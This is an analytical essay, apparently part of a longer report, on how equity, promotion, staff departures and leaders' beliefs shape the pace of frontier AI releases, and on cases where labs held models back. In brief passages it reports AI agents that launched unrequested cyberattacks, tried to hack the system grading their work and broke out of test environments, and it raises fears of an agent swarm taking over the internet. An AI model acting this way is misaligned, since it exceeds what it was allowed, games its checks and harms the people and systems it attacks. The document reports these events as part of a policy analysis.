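Start-ups usually pay engineers partly in shares that vest (become theirs) over time. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*, an investor research note, estimated that OpenAI's technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year around 2023, about a third of it in cash. At Anthropic, if an employee received $1 million of shares at the February 2026 valuation, those shares were worth almost $4 million when the company went public in November, ignoring dilution.

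Staff can often sell their shares earlier. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who has worked on safety, had sold more than $10 million of shares and still held millions of dollars' worth, according to Lopatto, who covered the court case between Musk and Altman for The Verge.

Altman foresaw the conflict before OpenAI existed. In an email to Musk, quoted in techyes.pages.dev's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, he proposed giving researchers a financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build". He suggested shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. OpenAI instead began paying staff in its own equity after it created a for-profit arm in 2019.

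One person's shares give that person little reason to hurry. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of a company worth $500 billion, and launching a model two weeks early would raise the company's value by 1%. The engineer would gain $50,000, but one person among thousands can rarely change the launch date. Shares should matter more for what staff demand or tolerate as a group. Executives can also hurry without owning shares. Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he was in charge when it rushed out GPT-4o a year later.

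The best evidence that employees' shares influenced a major decision comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. At least 725 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned (Good Morning America, *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted*, 2023). Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the sale could fall through if he did not return. Microsoft had offered to hire all the employees, but they disliked the idea, partly because they could lose money, according to a Business Insider report cited in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023).

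Altman returned after pressure from employees as well as investors, according to Fortune (2025). The employees had a financial reason to want him back, but they also had other reasons. The board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid without giving examples, so people could object to the dismissal without having any view about speed. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety research and had voted to remove Altman, also signed the letter. The decision was about who ran the company, not when it would release a model. It may still have affected later releases, because a future board that wants to restrain the chief executive now knows that it could lose the staff.

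Owning shares can also discourage staff from speaking out. In May 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited reporting by the journalist Kelsey Piper on OpenAI's exit agreements, under which employees who explained why they resigned would probably give up millions of dollars in vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms that month, and Altman said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Accounting research suggests that such incentives work. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting their finances, and that companies that granted more were more likely to avoid whistleblowers. Staff silence could affect speed indirectly, because outsiders can't object to a shortened test they never hear about.

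### Launches, promotion and invisible successes

Technology companies tend to promote people for results they can point to. Michael Lynch, a former Google engineer, wrote in 2018 that a promotion committee had turned him down because he couldn't show what his work on an old data system had achieved. He stopped doing tasks that wouldn't help his case and began writing code that only had to last until his promotion. His account is unusually direct evidence that a reward changed someone's behaviour, but it comes from one person, who wasn't building frontier AI.

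Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped create OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in July 2025 that the company had promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. His team built Codex in seven weeks, often working late into the night. He also saw many people working on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse. AI companies don't publish promotion records, so outsiders can't check whether people who ship models are promoted faster than people who delay them.

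Successful safety work is harder to point to. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, a 2001 article on manufacturing by Repenning and Sterman, describes how managers under pressure cut maintenance, see output rise before the damage appears, and conclude that the maintenance was unnecessary. Something similar could happen with AI tests. If an extra week of testing would catch a serious fault in one launch out of 20, a team that always skips that week has a 77% chance of getting through five launches without such a fault.

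David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). These reports gave safety staff a visible record of their work. But the reports accompany launches, so a team that persuaded OpenAI to cancel a model would normally have no such record.

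The people who assess safety staff may also care about speed. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article by aidatumpoint, describes how OpenAI merged safety and research in 2026 under Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen, the chief research officer. In his memo on the change, Chen wrote that release cycles had "come down greatly". The Next Web quotes him saying that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. The merger could have made safety staff more cautious about objecting, or made their objections more effective. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that September suggests that safety staff could still stop a launch.

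Staff might also fear losing their jobs if they urge caution. CNN (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". The available evidence doesn't show that she was punished for caution, but her colleagues may have thought she was.

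### Who leaves and who stays

A company could become less cautious because its cautious people quit, even if rewards didn't affect anyone's behaviour. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would increase its safety work to match each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work.

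Leike complained about how OpenAI's leaders divided the company's resources. That was a management decision, and it would have slowed his work whatever his colleagues earned. He joined Anthropic later that month, so the frontier developers as a group kept a cautious researcher whom OpenAI had lost.

Other safety staff left OpenAI around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned earlier in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen that year from about 30 to about 16. By comparison, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's employees stayed for at least two years. The safety group shrank much faster than that, losing almost half its members within months, although it was small and the count comes from one former employee.

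The departures of 2026 attracted more attention. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held OpenAI shares (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

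Coxon's sacrifice makes his fears more credible, but he offered little evidence about past decisions. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and Fortune (2026) criticised him for giving no specific example of leaders ignoring a warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that he believed the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Axios). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for himself, also replied publicly, writing that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

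Robinson, who had seen more launches from inside the company, wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. His essay is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted stronger incentives for safety from outside the company. OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", which it had done with GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier. Robinson's account is good evidence of haste, but constant deadlines could cause that haste even if shares and promotions played no part.

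The departures don't seem to have left only people who are comfortable with the pace. Axios wrote in 2024 that the resignations were at least as likely as not to be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's speed, but dissent has continued across the industry. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Kokotajlo, who has given talks to current employees since he left, told Mills that people at the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

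Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, AI companies don't mainly promote people who are untroubled by the risk. But worried employees don't always object. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it safe.

Hiring probably matters more than departures in a company that is growing quickly. If 300 people in a company of 1,000 want to go slower, and 20% of them leave in a year compared with 10% of the others, the cautious share falls from 30% to 28%. If the company then grows to 2,000 people and only one in ten new hires is cautious, the share drops to 18%. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to roughly 4,000 two years later, so at least four in five had joined since the letter about Altman. Robinson wrote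 that he never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI may have lacked such people because it didn't hire them, rather than because they left.

### Should cautious staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, argues that safety-minded staff should quit. He accepts that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns that staying can change what people believe, and writes that for years he played down the danger of his own research so that he could keep doing work he loved.

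Bengio has an interest in the answer because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. The main objection to his advice is that the companies would carry on with less cautious staff. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), written before Bengio's appeal, describes safety researchers who feel caught between continuing to take part in something harmful and making way for "less conscientious people". If half of the 300 cautious people in the example above quit at once, the cautious share of the staff would fall from 30% to 18% before the company hired anyone.

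Whether this would make the company faster depends on what those people had been doing. Murati delayed some of OpenAI's launches when safety teams asked her to, so removing people who make such requests would probably speed up releases. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, for instance by helping it follow instructions more reliably. A company that lost the people who do this work might take longer to produce something it could sell.

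A resignation can also inform the public. Lawfare argued in 2024 that people who leave give up perhaps their best opportunity to work on the problem they consider most important, so their departure should itself be taken as a warning. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Amodei called for slower progress later that month, though the timing doesn't establish that Coxon influenced him. Few resignations get this much attention, and each employee can give this warning only once. Benton used what he knew in another way, by leaving for METR.

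### Recruits who want caution

AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, who could use their bargaining power to ask for caution. Amodei believes this already works. He writes that when recruits say a practice drew them to Anthropic, rivals take an interest in it "almost without fail". But he doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and a rival can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. A rival might also copy a published safety policy but not a four-month delay.

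Hiring data are consistent with his account but don't confirm it. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for two years. But Anthropic's shares were also rising fast and its models were popular with programmers, so these figures don't show whether people joined for its safety practices or to get rich. OpenAI's reputation doesn't seem to have deterred many applicants. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in mid-2024, soon after Leike's departure, that jobs there were still highly sought after.

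An experiment outside AI separates these motives better. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) advertised short data-entry jobs and randomly varied the pay and whether the advertisement mentioned the employer's social responsibility. Mentioning it raised applications by about a quarter. AI companies could test Amodei's claim by asking everyone who declines a job offer for their main reason, then checking whether rivals changed the practices people cited most. Nobody has published data of this kind.

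Existing staff have forced an AI company to hold back at least once. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. The dispute was about how the military would use AI rather than how fast Google developed it, but like OpenAI's staff in 2023, Google's staff won by acting as a group, and they too owned shares.

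### Challenger and Wells Fargo

Official investigations of other organisations have had documents and witnesses that are rarely available for AI companies. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. All seven people on board died. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown. NASA officials challenged the advice. A senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

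The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised NASA's plan to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, after only nine in 1985. A House committee found that NASA's contract incentives emphasised saving money and meeting schedules over safety, but it blamed the accident mainly on years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal, and had not knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule.

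Thiokol's engineers worked for the same company as the managers who overruled them, and its contract with NASA paid them all, but they still asked for a delay. OpenAI's safety staff also asked for a delay before the launch of GPT-4o, and Murati refused. In both cases, ordinary employees objected despite their incentives, and their managers made the decision.

At Wells Fargo, by contrast, ordinary employees did the damage. The American bank set branch staff demanding targets for selling accounts and cards. In 2016 regulators fined it $185 million after staff had opened as many as two million accounts and cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for such practices.

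In a 2017 report, investigators for the bank's independent directors blamed the combination of sales targets and aggressive managers. The reason that rule-breaking employees gave most often was pressure to meet their targets rather than bonuses, though pay that rewarded sales had contributed. Some feared losing their jobs. The investigators also found that as the targets rose, customers put money into a smaller share of their new accounts, and that this share grew once the bank lowered the targets. Senior managers had set the targets and kept them for years despite warnings.

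Unlike a Wells Fargo branch employee, who could open a false account alone, a tester at an AI company can't release a model alone. If ordinary staff's rewards affect AI safety, it is more likely through small choices, such as whether to investigate one more odd result before a deadline. Researchers could look for this by comparing how many serious faults testers report near a launch date and at other times, ideally on the same model. A drop in reports before launches would resemble the pattern at Wells Fargo. If testers kept reporting faults and executives launched anyway, the company would look more like NASA and Thiokol in 1986.

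## Do developers believe that going faster is the safer course?

Many leaders of AI companies seem to believe sincerely that a careful developer should be at the front. But their arguments are better reasons for staying in the race than for hurrying once ahead, and one of them works only if the leader slows down later. Anthropic has narrowed its promise to slow down, and OpenAI's newest principles omit an old promise to stop competing.

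### Leading so that others follow

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, made an early version of the argument. It said OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have a good influence on AGI, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A company without a leading model can't study new dangers first, and rivals and governments have less reason to listen to it.

Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy also explains how this influence would work. Amodei expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, to match practices that attract good staff, and to face better-informed public oversight. He insists that the aim is not to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. By his account, the strategy requires a company to be near the front but does not require it to cut its testing short.

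Anthropic's scaling policy has had some success in encouraging similar safeguards elsewhere. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of the first version in September 2023. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and rivals might have written such policies anyway, but the timing is consistent with Anthropic having influenced them.

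However, Anthropic had this influence without being ahead, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model in September 2023. Anthropic's rivals also copied documents and filters, which use up much less of a lead than a four-month hold.

The strategy also has a drawback. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's practices are inadequate, especially since a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that the strategy works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully.

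### Keeping authoritarian states from being first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that it would be dangerous for foreign rivals to lead in AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. It could also change the military balance. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

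Anthropic thinks a long American lead would make AI safer. If Chinese companies were close behind, it argues, American companies would feel more pressure to release models without adequate testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic therefore wants policies that secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also make safety talks with China more productive.

This argument is about countries, though, and an American developer's nearest rivals are mostly American. Beating them by a month doesn't hold China back. Anthropic's main proposals, tighter chip controls and action against distillation, would lengthen the American lead without any developer having to hurry.

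Slowing down might not set the United States back much either. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by only 1% to 2%.

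In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a small advantage in one model would turn into military dominance. The argument for racing also suits the people who make it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data to AI developers, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang placed it the day after attending Trump's inauguration.

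### The cost of delay

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If Amodei is right about AI and it would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths.

But a catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people alive today. A year's delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", so the benefits of AI are a weak reason for him to oppose delay, and he no longer opposes it.

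A developer can't rely fully on both the argument that delay harms patients and the usual argument against pausing alone, which is that competitors would carry on. If competitors would soon release an equally good model, patients lose little when one company waits. If they wouldn't, that company's pause does slow progress at the frontier.

New medicines also face other delays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and warns that AI could overload that system with new candidates. Faster approval might therefore help patients more than releasing a model four months earlier.

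### Something to study

Some developers argue that safety researchers need capable models to work on. Amodei says this is why the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

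He is probably right about some alignment research, because nobody can observe how a model deceives people until it is able to. But other safety work takes years regardless of how capable the models are. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, and says that stronger models are available before such studies finish. It also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers is currently impossible and will probably require government help.

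Legislation is slow too. In June 2026 Amodei worried that the first government measures were at least a year behind the technology. A pause in 2023 would have given evaluators, security engineers and legislators time they turned out to need. Amodei argues that early laws could easily have missed the real dangers, because nobody knew then what form the risks would take. That is a fair point about legislation, but it doesn't apply to security.

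### Saving a lead for later

If researchers learn most from models that are nearly dangerous, a developer should perhaps stay ahead now and use that lead to slow down when such models arrive. Suppose a month of safety work then would reduce the risk five times as much as a month today. A leader that pauses now would use its time on fairly harmless models, and a rival might catch up before it reaches the dangerous ones, leaving it no time for the more useful work.

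The plan works only if the lead lasts, the developer recognises the right moment, and the developer then stops. If each step has a 60% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the plan works 21.6% of the time. If a saved month is worth five times as much as a month spent now, saving it is then only slightly better, with an expected value of 1.08 months. If each step has a 50% chance, saving the month achieves less than two-thirds as much as spending it now.

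There are good reasons to doubt all three steps. The best public model has recently stayed ahead of other companies' models for a few months at most. A developer can't save a lead for later, because it has to keep advancing to stay ahead, and Amodei himself says this speeds up everyone else. The American lead over China is longer, but no single company controls it.

Recognising the moment has already proved difficult. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to create weapons was low. After more than nine months and a great deal of work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single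 "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent harm and be clear enough to persuade governments.

Amodei's view of the right moment changed over 2026. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that much stronger action should wait for stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". In June he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and called for binding rules, but thought it too early for the strictest ones. By September he wanted to slow the development of AI itself. This is roughly how someone waiting for the right moment would behave. But if AI is now improving much faster, as he believes, the eight months before he wanted a slowdown may have been valuable.

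The last step, stopping, may be the hardest, because a lead is worth most commercially when models are most powerful, and that is when developers will be most tempted to break the plan. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. Karnofsky may therefore have been too pessimistic, but a delay of weeks is much easier than one that uses up a whole lead.

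### What companies have promised in writing

A developer that intends to spend its lead later could commit to doing so in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published conditions under which they would change course because of a rival.

| Policy | Condition | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first | Stop competing and help that project |
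| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly relax its own requirements |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
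| Anthropic's scaling policy | All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety | Delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good |

The Charter's promise applies when OpenAI is behind. OpenAI suggested that it might take effect once another project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A competitor could meet that condition now. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away, though it could also take much longer. OpenAI hasn't invoked the promise, and it could argue that Anthropic doesn't share its values or that Amodei's forecast is too optimistic.

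In April, Altman (2026) set out a newer list of principles in *Our principles*. Euronews (2026) noted that the list no longer mentions stepping aside for another project. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and Altman didn't say that the new principles replaced it, so it is unclear whether the Charter's promise to step aside still stands.

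OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, set conditions for relaxing the company's requirements after a rival's release. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless, because customers could already get the dangerous help elsewhere.

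A company that is clearly ahead can't easily use this exception, since no rival has a system as dangerous as its own. But the exception doesn't require the company to spend extra time on safety. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance OpenAI needs. OpenAI said in 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

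In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. In Gan's model, by contrast, one company's restraint still lowered the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic could fairly object that the model assumes all developers are equally careful.

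The new policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, leaves a large gap. Anthropic promises to delay if it is well ahead or if its competitors are careful. But if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic's promise about how it would act as the leader could matter soon. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as, roughly, one that could replace all its research staff or one whose research help has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which comes close to the second definition. In July 2026 Anthropic revised this threshold and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

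Karnofsky gives another reason for dropping the old promise, which required Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. His account is credible because it reflects badly on the company's risk assessments. But weakening the promise removes only one source of that pressure, since a finding of high risk could still reduce the company's sales.

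EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is planning a new policy on the speed of its research. The policy may fill part of the gap.

### Does it matter who wins?

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject an assumption behind much of the case for leading, that a careful company would build a safer superintelligence. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to the book, compares AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who at least had a well-understood machine and a safety manual. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company's good intentions would make no difference, because present methods don't reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend, and humanity can't learn by trial and error if the first serious error is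 fatal.

Whether racing is safer depends partly on how much less dangerous a careful winner would be than a careless one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a careful winner would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 40%. If racing raises the careful company's chance of winning from 30% to 60%, the overall risk falls from 34% to 28%. Racing is then worthwhile as long as speeding everyone up adds less than 6 percentage points of risk. If the chances of catastrophe are 95% and 97% instead, the benefit shrinks to 0.6 points, and the risk added by almost any acceleration would outweigh it.

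Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of failure is hard to justify, given how little anyone knows about AI systems that don't exist yet. Amodei is confident in the other direction. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. But a race can be a bad idea even if both views are wrong. In the first example, the careful company does harm if its efforts to lead add 7 points of risk.

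### Conviction or rationalisation?

People can sincerely hold a belief that suits them. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to take this position" on reducing the risks, because no other position would justify Anthropic's strategy. Quartz described Amodei's January warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". These remarks give reason for suspicion but don't show that he is wrong.

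Developers held these beliefs before AI made them rich. Four years before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge, and Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016. But anyone who concluded that building AI was too dangerous would have been unlikely to found an AI company, so the industry's leaders would mostly believe in building it even if the arguments for doing so were poor.

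The companies' behaviour is more informative when the same beliefs call for a sacrifice. Both companies still hold that careful developers should build advanced AI. But each had made promises that could have made it stop, and Anthropic has replaced its own with a narrower one, while Altman omitted OpenAI's from the new principles. Rationalisation would produce this pattern, but so could honest learning, if the companies discovered that their early promises were unworkable, as Karnofsky says Anthropic did.

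A developer could make its sincerity easier to judge by saying in advance what evidence would make it stop and letting outsiders decide whether that evidence had appeared. A company that only wanted an excuse for speed would have little reason to agree to this.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for slower progress and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

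His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't slow its research, so the announcement alone did not spend any of Anthropic's lead.

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, responded favourably, but governments did not. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", while China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering". John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that he had been inclined to think the calls were purely for show, but that it hardly mattered because neither the US nor China wanted to slow down.

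Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning at the time. A common speed limit would tend to keep companies in their current order, and Amodei promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But if the plan helped only Anthropic, Altman and Musk had little reason to support it. They may have wanted protection from newer competitors, or they may have been worried too. Models of shared hazard predict that even a worried company would rather slow down with its rivals than alone, so preferring a joint slowdown doesn't show whether a company is motivated by worry or commercial advantage.

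Anthropic's requests to lawmakers are more revealing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that a draft bill leaked from the company would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. But in November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should let states go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Those terms would burden Anthropic, and a company interested only in protecting its position would be unlikely to propose them.

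## When have leaders held back, and what was different?

Leading developers have held models back for safety reasons several times since 2019, but they nearly always delayed a release while continuing to work on the next model. The clearest pauses in training, by OpenAI and then Anthropic, came only in 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments and attacked real computer systems. These cases weaken the claim that competition gives a leader no choice but to keep going, though most of the holds set developers back less than a full halt of the same length would have.

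### Claude Mythos

Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies responsible for critical software. The partners could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic wrote that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

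Anthropic also said that before ending the hold, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to refine them first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the trusted partners, found the security risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

Access later widened to several hundred organisations that work on infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. The general release came on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Existing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

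In October, Amodei listed the hold among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as Constantin reports. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over its leaked safety bill, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Caution also explains only part of the four months from February to June, because any new model needs some testing before release. If Anthropic would normally have taken two months, caution added the other two.

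Anthropic mainly gave up a commercial lead by holding back Mythos. Delaying a release doesn't have to slow training, and Anthropic had an updated version of Mythos ready by June, so it evidently continued development. But it had sold Mythos-class models to the general public for only about three months when GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came close to matching Mythos at building cyberattacks.

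### Other explanations for the Mythos hold

Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. It charged Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. TechCentral.ie reports that after the general release, many subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost only until June 22, and then had to spend credits until Anthropic could include it in their plans again.

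This suggests the model was expensive to run and capacity was short. But a company short only of chips can charge more, as Anthropic did in June. It doesn't need to build new safeguards or choose customers for their role in cyber defence. Scarcity more likely made it easier to hold the model back, since Anthropic lost nothing by turning away customers it could not have served.

Publicity is another possible motive. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* mentions observers who suspected Anthropic of trying to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. The company was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell advertises its power. But the UK's AI Security Institute and the defenders who used the model both found that the danger was real. Anthropic could also have gotten the publicity by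 announcing the same abilities and selling the model immediately.

The US government may also have pressed for restrictions. Anthropic said in June that it was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government, and OpenAI staggered its release of GPT-5.6 that month at officials' request. Officials were influencing releases by then, and they may have affected how quickly Anthropic widened access. But this doesn't show that they asked for the original restrictions in April, and they did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 to everyone.

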